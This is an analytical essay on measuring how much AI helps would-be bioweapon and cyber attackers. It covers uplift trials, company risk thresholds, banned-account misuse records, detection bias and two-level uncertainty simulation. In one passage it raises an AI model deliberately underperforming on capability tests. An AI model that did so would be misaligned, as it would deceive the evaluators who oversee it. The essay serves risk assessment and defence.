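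The extreme cases are unlikely, but some hindrance is plausible. Hong and colleagues found that the AI models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved assembling DNA. Hindrance would also matter for risk, because an attacker who learned when to ignore the AI could succeed in any case where working with or without it would succeed. In the last row of the table, 25% of such attackers would succeed instead of 15%, an uplift of 15 percentage points instead of 5.

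Testing the same people with and without AI gives more information, but it can also mislead. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built a benchmark of eight simple hacking tasks to measure whether AI models help low-skilled attackers and whether the code they write works. In their human study, 38 novices made 101 attempts. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Among people who did tasks both with and without this code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers.

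That suggests AI helps weaker people most, but luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone is equally skilled, AI has no effect, and each attempt is equally likely to reach two steps or four. People who reached two steps without AI will average three with it, which closes half the gap to those who reached four. If Che and colleagues ranked people by the same unaided attempts they used to measure improvement, some of the 47% comes from luck. Ranking people by a separate test would remove this effect.

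### Why differences between novices and experts are hard to detect

Comparing the average effect for novices with the average effect for experts does not require observing anyone twice. It does require many more people. Suppose that a trial has N participants, half with AI and half without, and that σ is the standard deviation of their results. If half of the participants are novices and half are experts, the standard errors are

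$$\text{SE of the average effect} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{SE of the difference in effects} = \sqrt{2}\times\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N/2}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects is twice that of the average effect, because each group's effect is estimated from only half of the sample and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many participants as detecting the average effect itself. Detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many.

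RAND's easiest chain shows how demanding this is. The effects of 18 and 5 points differ by 13. If RAND's 157 participants had included equal numbers of novices and technical people, and about a fifth of them had completed the chain, the standard error of that difference would be about 13 points as well. The trial would have had a 17% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points. An 80% chance would have required about 1,200 people. (The equal split and the completion rate are assumptions for this calculation.)

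Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's effect on how well participants grew cells varied with prior biology experience, prior use of AI or nonverbal reasoning, and did not detect any differences. With 153 participants, they could have detected only a very large difference. Biology experience also varied little, with 84% of participants scoring in the bottom third of the scale.

The estimated link between nonverbal reasoning and success was almost the same for people without AI (odds ratio 1.95) and people with AI (1.84), and a direct test found no sign of a difference (P = 0.90). The link was statistically significant only in the group without AI, but that is not evidence that AI makes reasoning ability less important.

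*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices because they can ask better questions and check the answers. In a hacking contest run by the company Hack The Box, experienced teams did better with AI agents but less-skilled teams did worse, according to SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The contest had 1,078 teams, far more than the number of people in RAND's study. But nobody assigned the 120 teams that used AI to do so, so the weaker teams among them may have differed in other ways from the weaker teams without AI.

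### Anthropic's trials with novices and PhD scientists

Anthropic's trials mostly score written plans, which is cheaper than laboratory work and lets the company test each new model. In a 2025 trial, people without specialist knowledge had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. Each group had eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

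To test Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

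Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. An average is poorly suited to testing for a danger that could come from one person. If one of the 12 had written a perfect protocol and the other 11 had made five critical failures each, the average would have been 4.6, which is worse than the actual result. The number of critical failures is also a poor measure of the chance of success, since two critical failures ruin a protocol as surely as six.

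In a separate trial with a better test for this purpose, ten PhD biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. A single plan that was both credible and substantially improved by AI would have counted as notable, but none met that standard. Ten people are too few, however, to rule out a dangerous minority. If one biologist in 20 could write such a plan, a sample of ten would have a 60% chance of including none of them. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of biologists who could do so extends to 31%.

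Anthropic's comparisons between more and less expert users are smaller still. In an exercise with Claude Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, worked on designing a defence against a crop disease. Three were experts in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three expert teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time, and this result would be only slightly less likely if experts had a small advantage. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how far apart the generalists and experts would have been without it.

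When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two expert teams narrowly outscored three generalist teams. Graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic concluded that generalists largely close the gap with experts, who keep a modest edge. It also observed that people who know how to challenge the model catch more of its errors.

That observation could explain why users disagree about who benefits. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. In chemistry, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more useful to people with more expertise. Self-reports are therefore weak evidence about how much uplift differs between novices and experts, and graded results from groups large enough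 to compare would be much better.

### From a trial result to a risk estimate

Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biology too sparse to support a numerical risk limit, although they were willing to calculate one for cyberattacks. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* were more willing to quantify biological risk. They predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of Hong and colleagues' trial found a fivefold uplift.

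These two numbers are consistent if novices account for a quarter of the risk without AI and nobody else gains anything, since 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2. They are also consistent if everyone gains the same laboratory skill but other obstacles stop most of those who become able to do the laboratory work. If a later trial finds that experts gain fivefold too, the risk under the first explanation would be five times the original level instead of twice. Under the second, it would stay at about twice, because the forecast already assumed that experts gain.

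## Reference attackers in company thresholds and records of real misuse

A trial measures AI's effect on one kind of person, and AI companies write some of their safety thresholds the same way. They specify a *reference attacker*, a type of person whom an AI model should not help too much, instead of considering the whole population of attackers.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. The model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model can carry out the whole process itself with suitable equipment. Anthropic's biological thresholds have referred to people with basic technical backgrounds and to teams with expert support, while Google DeepMind's have referred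 to actors with low to medium resources.

OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It was still using the levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity (quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

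### An expert with a known pathogen

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises its High threshold as a "novice pursuing a known pathogen" and its Critical threshold as an "expert pursuing a novel pathogen". Both the attacker and the pathogen change between the two levels, which leaves no threshold for a novice pursuing a novel pathogen or an expert pursuing a known one.

| | Known pathogen | Novel pathogen |
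|---|---|---|
| Novice | High | Not named |
| Expert | Not named | Critical |

A model that could guide a novice to a novel pathogen would presumably also help an expert, so it would reach Critical anyway. Leaving out the expert with a known pathogen is more serious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, puts a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of three tiers.

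A novice threshold is a poor guide to total risk when most of the baseline risk comes from other people. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, biology PhDs account for 74% of expected attacks without AI. If an AI model doubled their laboratory success rate and helped no one else, expected attacks would rise by 74%, but the AI model would not meet the part of the threshold about novices. An AI model that helped only PhDs is unlikely, though, given how much AI already helps novices with biology on a computer.

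OpenAI considers other attackers when it designs safeguards. It lists lone wolves, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents, and has developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different attacker and pathogen. But it does not publish how many attackers of each type it expects or how much risk each type contributes.

"Novice" also covers a range of people. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", while Clymer and colleagues' novices may have no relevant experience. In the first section's invented population, AI gave the 900 novices a tenfold uplift, raising their chance of success by 0.9 percentage points. Counting the 90 trained attackers as novices too would lower the group's uplift to 4.2 times but raise its average gain to 1.7 percentage points.

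### What a test can settle

The advantage of a reference attacker is that researchers can recruit people who resemble one, as Hong and colleagues did with novices.

Even so, a trial result alone does not show whether a model has crossed the threshold, because OpenAI attaches no number to "meaningful". OpenAI also compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while recent trials compare it with today's internet. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed with 2021 tools, and 10% would succeed with either an existing free AI model or a new one. The new model gives a fivefold uplift over 2021 tools but no uplift over what attackers already have.

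When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI sometimes assumes the worst. In 2025, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High although it said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty about one type of attacker, but it does not address variability among attackers, because the judgment still covers only novices.

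The amount of risk once a model crosses a threshold also depends on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose AI raises each novice's chance of success by one in 10,000, and each would-be attacker makes one attempt a year. AI would add one success a century if there were 100 such novices and ten a year if there were 100,000, although the trial result would be the same in both cases.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds in the Preparedness Framework name no human attacker. The Critical level, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". (The legal framework is slightly different, since its middle cyber tier refers to uplift for "small organizations".)

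A company can test whether a model needs a skilled attacker's guidance without recruiting any attackers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had experts supervise the model for safety but forbade them to give it ideas or direct its research. Astra broke into a test version of a web browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. This test leaves out differences in human skill, but risk modelers still have to estimate who could get access to such a model and what they would do with it.

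### 832 banned accounts

Records of actual misuse are one possible source for those estimates. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a database of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. The sample includes only banned accounts for which investigators had enough detail to identify the techniques.

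Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the threat from the user, including intent, technical sophistication and attempts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more were for how far the AI model could help and how the user accessed it, and up to 30 were for actual or potential harm. Claude graded sophistication from the user's prompts and tools, considering factors such as the operator's skill and whether the tools were custom-made or widely available.

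The average score was 46.8. Guru and colleagues report that 33.5% of accounts were medium-risk or higher in the first six months and 56.1% in the second. They do not report how many users were novices, skilled criminals or state hackers. They mention seeing more "low- and mid-skill actors" using AI inside victims' networks, but give no count.

The score depends on both the attacker and the AI, so the risk levels can't be used as a measure of attacker skill. If Anthropic released a more capable model, the same person making the same requests could score higher.

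Guru and colleagues take the rise in the share of higher-risk accounts from 33.5% to 56.1% as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, while acknowledging that better detection may have contributed. A fairly modest change in detection could explain the whole rise. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts went from 0.50 to 1.28, which would happen if the true mix of users stayed the same and Anthropic became about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. The shares also don't show whether the total number of attackers grew.

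Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of this data for the telecommunications company's 2026 report on data breaches, then added a twelfth month for its own analysis. Similar findings in the two reports would therefore not be independent confirmation.

### Does skill predict risk?

Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it explains about 8% of the variation. They conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets from AI, and that the ability to have AI run many steps of an attack matters more. In one of their cases, the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Jackson and colleagues also cite, the attacker had the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

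If this is right, dividing cyberattackers into novices and experts may be less useful than it seems. But the score does not measure uplift, because it includes no estimate of what each attacker could have done without AI. Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so that a dangerous case still stands out when one element is missing. They write that the scores "are not predictions" of whether an attack will succeed.

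The way accounts enter the records could also weaken the correlation between skill and risk. Suppose a service has 1,000 malicious accounts, of which 400 are unskilled and low-risk, 400 are skilled and high-risk, and 100 are of each mixed type. The correlation is 0.6. If the company catches only 100 of the unskilled, low-risk accounts but all of the others, the correlation among the accounts it catches is 0.3. These numbers are invented, but a company might well miss people who know little and do little.

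### Correcting for who gets caught

Skill can make attackers harder or easier to detect. Skilled attackers may be better at disguising their requests, splitting work between accounts or using another company's AI. Beginners may escape attention because they achieve little, and records that require detailed evidence could leave out people who gave up quickly.

In an invented example, a company has records of 100 attackers, of whom 80 are low-skill and 20 are skilled. It detects 40% of low-skill attackers and 10% of skilled ones. The 80 records therefore represent 200 low-skill attackers, and the 20 records represent 200 skilled ones. Low-skill attackers make up 80% of the records but only 50% of all attackers.

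In general, if s is the recorded share of low-skill attackers and k is how many times as likely the company is to detect them as skilled attackers, then

$$\text{true low-skill share} = \frac{s/k}{s/k + (1-s)}$$

With a recorded share of 80%, different values of k give very different populations.

| Detection of low-skill attackers relative to skilled ones | True share of low-skill attackers |
|---|---|
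| A quarter as likely | 94% |
| Equally likely | 80% |
| Twice as likely | 67% |
| Four times as likely | 50% |
| Ten times as likely | 29% |

Collecting more records would not help choose between these rows. With 832 records, the usual 95% margin of error on a share of 80% is already under three percentage points, and that margin covers only chance variation in who the company caught.

The correction changes the expected harm more than the uplift ratio. In the first section, novices had a 0.1% chance of success without AI and 1% with it, while trained attackers had 5% and 15%. At those rates, a modeller who believed the recorded 80% share of novices would expect AI to add 10.9 successes among the example's 400 attackers, an uplift of 3.5 times. With the correct share of 50%, the modeller would expect AI to add 21.8 successes, an uplift of 3.1 times.

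Estimating the number of attackers takes more information than estimating the mix. If the same detected cases were 4% and 1% of the two groups instead of 40% and 10%, the true shares would still be equal, but there would be 4,000 attackers instead of 400.

A company could measure detection by asking testers of known skill to imitate attackers. Suppose it caught 20 of 50 low-skill testers and 5 of 50 skilled ones. The estimated ratio of the two detection rates would be four, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 9.8. The true share of low-skill attackers could then be anywhere from 29% to 71%, even if the testers behaved exactly like real attackers. Comparing bans with police investigations would be another check, although the police may also find careless criminals more easily.

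Errors in grading skill can also make skilled attackers seem more common than they are, especially when they are rare. If only 5% of detected users are skilled and the grader is right 90% of the time for both skilled and unskilled users, it will label 14% of detected users as skilled, and about two-thirds of those labels will be wrong. AI agents could make such errors more common, because a beginner's account may contain sophisticated work that the agent did, while an expert may delegate the same work with a few simple instructions.

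### Which model inputs could records replace?

Records like Anthropic's could replace guesses for some of the inputs in misuse models, provided that the modeller corrects for detection.

| Input | What misuse records can provide | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of skill levels | Shares among detected accounts | Detection rate at each level |
| Number of attackers | A rough minimum | Undetected attackers and users of other AI systems |
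| Steps where attackers use AI | Requests for help with each step | Steps they do without AI or never reach |
| Time invested | Dates of each account's activity | How long users would have continued without a ban |
| Chance of success | Some signs of progress | Reliable outcomes for most attempts |
| Baseline without AI | Almost nothing | What the same people would have done |

Even the minimum number of attackers is rough, because one person may use several accounts and one account may serve a whole group.

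The evidence on which attack steps people used AI for is probably the most useful. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of the accounts used AI to develop attack tools or other resources, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. SaferAI's experts had to estimate AI's effect on each step without such data. But a low percentage does not necessarily mean that AI is unhelpful at that step. If only 10% of users got inside a network, 6.5% of all users would be about two-thirds of those who had a reason to use AI for this step. As with success rates in an attack chain, the modeller needs the percentage among attackers who reached the step.

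Account histories could also help estimate the distribution of attackers' patience in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. If a company bans someone after ten days, that person was willing to spend at least that long. Treating ten days as the full time they would have spent would underestimate attackers' patience, and the error would be largest for the groups that the company catches fastest.

These records cover cyberattacks, so they are little help in estimating how many people would attempt bioterrorism. They also provide no baseline for attacks without AI, because everyone in them used AI. Older police and insurance records could help establish that baseline, but they would need their own correction for uncaught attackers and unreported attacks.

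## Simulating attackers and ignorance in separate loops

Even with good trials and corrected misuse records, a modeller would still be unsure how many attackers there are, how skilled they are and how much an AI system helps each kind of attacker. A two-level simulation separates this uncertainty from the differences between attackers by putting one loop inside another.

1. The outer loop draws one possible state of the world, which means one value for each fact that is fixed but unknown. These facts include the number of attackers, the mix of types, and each type's chance of success with and without AI.
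2. The inner loop holds those facts fixed and draws individual attackers, each with their own skill, resources and intent. It also draws the luck of each attempt, then counts the successes for the year.
3. The inner loop repeats this many times, with and without AI, to produce two distributions of successes for that state of the world.
4. The outer loop then draws another state of the world, and the process starts again.

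The result is a family of distributions. The spread within each one comes from variability, and the differences between them come from uncertainty.

The inner loop should sample each attacker's traits jointly, because skilled people may also be more patient. If an attack has several steps, the same skill level should apply to all of them, which avoids the error of multiplying average success rates.

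Some unknowns affect every attacker at once, so they belong in the outer loop. Murray and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is more capable than its test results suggest, either because the testers failed to draw out its full capabilities or because it deliberately underperformed. They expect that this possibility would be the most influential input in a risk model that included it.

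### Origins in pollution studies

The method comes from health and environmental risk assessment. The National Academies' *Waste Incineration and Public Health* (2000) explains that people's exposure to pollution differs with where they live, how fast they breathe and what they eat. Assessors know these differences only imperfectly. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in engineering as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

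Hoffman and Hammonds (1994), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Assessments*, explain that a single loop over the assessor's uncertainty is enough to estimate one fixed quantity, such as the average person's exposure. Estimating how exposure varies across a population requires two loops, which produce many alternative versions of the true distribution.

In the same year, the National Research Council complained that the US Environmental Protection Agency was still relying on "magic numbers". The phrase came from the agency's former head William Ruckelshaus, who had called for distributions a decade earlier. In 1995, the EPA followed the Council's recommendation and advised assessors to distinguish variability from uncertainty.

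The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) modeled deliberate attacks at two levels in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. It represented an attack as a tree of up to 17 stages, each with several possible outcomes. For each of 28 biological agents, DHS drew 500 sets of probabilities from experts' ranges and calculated the distribution of deaths for each set.

### Five, ten or 20 experts

Suppose the modeller knows that the invented population of 1,000 attackers contains 90 trained people, but thinks it equally likely that there are five, ten or 20 experts. The rest are novices. With only three possibilities, the modeller can calculate the results directly.

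| Experts | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI | Uplift ratio | Extra successes from AI | Chance of 20 or more successes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.9 | 25.6 | 3.2 times | 17.6 | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 10.4 | 28.5 | 2.7 times | 18.1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 15.4 | 34.4 | 2.2 times | 19.0 | 10% |

The uplift ratio is almost 50% higher if five of the 1,000 people are experts than if 20 are, even though the modeller is unsure about only 15 people. The number of extra successes, and so the added harm, is only slightly higher with 20 experts, because AI adds little to what experts can already do.

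Hoffman and Hammonds point out that two loops allow a modeller to make two kinds of statement about a population. In this example, the first is that 0.5%, 1% or 2% of attackers have at least a 50% chance of success without AI, depending on how many are experts. The second is that the 15th most skilled attacker has a 50% chance of success if there are 20 experts and a 5% chance otherwise.

The two kinds of spread can also be measured separately. If X is the number of successes and θ is the state of the world, then

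$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid\theta]\big)$$

Without AI, the variance is 17.8, of which 8.1 comes from differences in luck between attempts and 9.7 from not knowing the number of experts.

A real outer loop would include other unknowns, such as how much AI helps each type of attacker. If a novice's chance of success with AI could be 3% instead of 1%, the possible uplifts would range from 2.2 to 5.5 times instead of 2.2 to 3.2.

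### Three kinds of single loop

A model with one loop can leave out the uncertainty, leave out the luck, or mix the two. The table shows the result each option would give for the year without AI.

| Method | Expected successes | Chance of 20 or more successes |
|---|---|---|
| Luck only, using the average number of experts | 11.2 | 0.4% |
| Uncertainty only | 7.9, 10.4 or 15.4 | Not calculated |
| Both in one loop | 11.2 | 3.4% |
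| Both in separate loops | 7.9, 10.4 or 15.4 | Almost zero, 0.1% or 10% |

Among published AI misuse models, Clymer and colleagues' simulation of a shared jailbreak leaves out uncertainty, SaferAI's cyber models leave out luck, and Righetti's bioterrorism model mixes the two.

Mixing the two gives the right overall chance of a bad year, 3.4%, but does not show that nearly all of it comes from the case with 20 experts. An analyst therefore could not tell whether learning the number of experts would be useful.

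A mixed loop also estimates uplift poorly. If an analyst divided the successes in each simulated year with AI by those in a simulated year without it, luck alone would often give ratios below 2 or above 4, even if there were exactly ten experts and the true uplift was 2.7. A two-level simulation avoids this problem because the analyst averages the successes within each state of the world before dividing.

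### Whether to pay for research

Research can reduce only the outer spread. If investigators learned exactly how many experts there were, the standard deviation of the number of successes without AI would fall from 4.2 to about 2.8. Further research on the attackers' mix or average success rates would not lower it below that.

Narrowing the spread may not be worthwhile. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, stress that information has no value if it cannot change a decision, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

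Suppose each successful attack costs $1 million, and a defence that stops all attacks by experts costs $8 million. With AI available, the experts would succeed three, six or 12 times on average, depending on how many of them there are. The defence would save $7 million on average, which is less than it costs. But if research showed that there were 20 experts, the defence would save $12 million, for a net gain of $4 million. There is a one in three chance of that result, so the research is worth up to $1.3 million.

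SaferAI can use a single loop for this kind of analysis because its loop contains only uncertainty. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI found that the model's four factors contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty about total risk. Research on just one factor would therefore leave much of that uncertainty.

### Which attackers to target

Targeting safeguards at particular attackers works only if attackers differ, so it depends on the inner spread. With ten experts, AI adds 8.1 successes by novices, 9 by trained attackers and 1 by experts. If a developer could stop all 90 trained attackers from using the AI system, it would prevent 9 successes, whereas stopping 90 attackers chosen at random would prevent only 1.6. A model of the average attacker would give 1.6 in both cases.

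Trained attackers account for more of the added harm than either of the other groups whether there are five, ten or 20 experts, so a developer who could block only one group should not pay to count the experts. Research on how much AI helps novices could be worth paying for, because novices would be the better target if their chance of success with AI is 3% instead of 1%. Blocking them would then prevent 26 successes.

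### The label depends on the question

Under the pragmatic definition that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen use, the same quantity can be variability in one model and uncertainty in another, which makes the choice of loop look arbitrary. But the choice can affect decisions. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, a study of safety margins at nuclear power plants, warns that conclusions may not hold if the labels change and that analysts need a defensible basis for the labels they choose.

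The number of experts, for example, is a fixed unknown in a one-year forecast and belongs in the outer loop. In a ten-year forecast, it could stay the same or change every year as people come and go. The expected number of years with 20 or more successes without AI is 0.34 in both cases. But if the number of experts stays the same, there is a 22% chance of at least one such year and about a 2% chance of three or more. If it changes at random every year, the chances are 29% and 0.4%.

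The label depends on the question, but it is not arbitrary. The modeller has to decide whether the quantity is the same for every attacker and every year in the forecast. If the modeller is unsure, the outer loop can include both possibilities.

Separating the loops can also confuse readers. The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* warns that people may misread upper and lower bounds on a probability. A reader told that the chance of a bad year is "between 0% and 10%" might not know to use the average, 3.4%, for a decision about the coming year. The range shows how much that figure could change if the modeller learned how many experts there were.

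### When averages are enough

Separate loops are unnecessary when a decision depends only on average harm. In the example, a single loop correctly gives 11.2 expected successes without AI and 29.5 with it.

A committee of the National Research Council went further in its 2008 review of the DHS assessment. It recommended asking experts for a single probability for each outcome instead of a distribution, which would remove the outer level. The proof is in the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the uncertain probability of outcome i, and f<sub>i</sub>(d) the distribution of deaths d if that outcome occurs. The overall distribution of deaths is then

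$$f(d) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}[x_i]\,f_i(d)$$

The formula uses only the average of each x<sub>i</sub>, so the rest of the experts' distribution has no effect. The committee acknowledged that its simplification would lose the "family of risk curves", but saw no use for those curves in the analyses that DHS was planning.

The proof is correct for a single event, and for a whole attack if the modeller's uncertainties about the different steps are unrelated. It does not work for a year with many attacks that share the same unknown. Replacing the uncertain number of experts with its average leaves the expected number of successes unchanged, but lowers the chance of 20 or more successes from 3.4% to 0.4%. The committee also wanted DHS to remove the frequency of attacks and the possibility of repeated attacks from its model, the parts where the outer level would have mattered most.

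### The cost of a second loop

Two loops need more information than a model of the average attacker. The example uses six success rates and the sizes of three groups, rather than two success rates and the total number of attackers. Experts would have to give a range for each number. SaferAI's method already takes experts up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. In earthquake research, the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* found that following guidance to treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately would take up much, if not most, of the effort in an analysis.

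Murray and colleagues list two-level simulation as a possible extension, and they do not give the extra computation as their reason for leaving out the second loop.

A modeller can limit the extra work by using the second loop selectively. The computer can simulate luck from the success rates experts have already given. Dividing attackers into types means asking experts more questions, so it makes most sense where AI helps some types much more than others or where a safeguard could target one type. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a model this simple.

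### Attackers who choose

A more serious problem is that a simulation treats attackers' decisions as random draws. In the 2006 assessment, experts estimated the probability of each choice an attacker might make. The National Research Council's committee objected that these probabilities would stay the same even if a new discovery completely changed the expected harm from one of the agents. It argued that attackers' choices should be an output of the analysis instead of an input.

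Brown and Cox show how this can lead to a bad decision. In their example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the death toll to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker knows only these odds, they will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

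But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. They will then choose B 60% of the time and switch to A the other 40%. In this case, expected deaths are 180,000 if defenders concentrate on B and 144,000 if they protect against both plans.

A two-level simulation can handle this example. Whether plan B works is a fixed fact that the defender does not know, so the outer loop draws a value for it. In the inner loop, attackers can investigate before choosing a plan, and some can find out more than others. Their choices become an output of the simulation, as the committee wanted.

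The modeller still has to know what attackers can find out. If the defender does not know this, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. In the example, concentrating on B leads to 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker cannot investigate and 180,000 if they can investigate B. Protecting against both leads to 120,000 and 144,000, so its worst case is better.

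The committee proposed several other ways to model attackers' decisions. In one, from the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the defender invests first, the attacker sees those investments and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage. DHS (2008) replied that this was worst-case planning, because terrorists do not always know which choices will do the most harm and even the US government cannot always predict this. It added that its experts had already considered attackers' reasoning when estimating the probabilities.

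DHS is probably right that attackers make mistakes, and an inner loop could give attackers different beliefs about what will work. But probabilities that experts estimated before a new defence was introduced may be wrong afterwards, even if the experts carefully considered attackers' reasoning.

The same applies to safeguards on AI systems. In the example with ten experts, blocking the 90 trained attackers prevents 9 successful attacks and blocking the novices prevents 8.1. If more than one in ten of the trained attackers evaded the block, for example by posing as legitimate researchers, blocking the novices would prevent more successful attacks.
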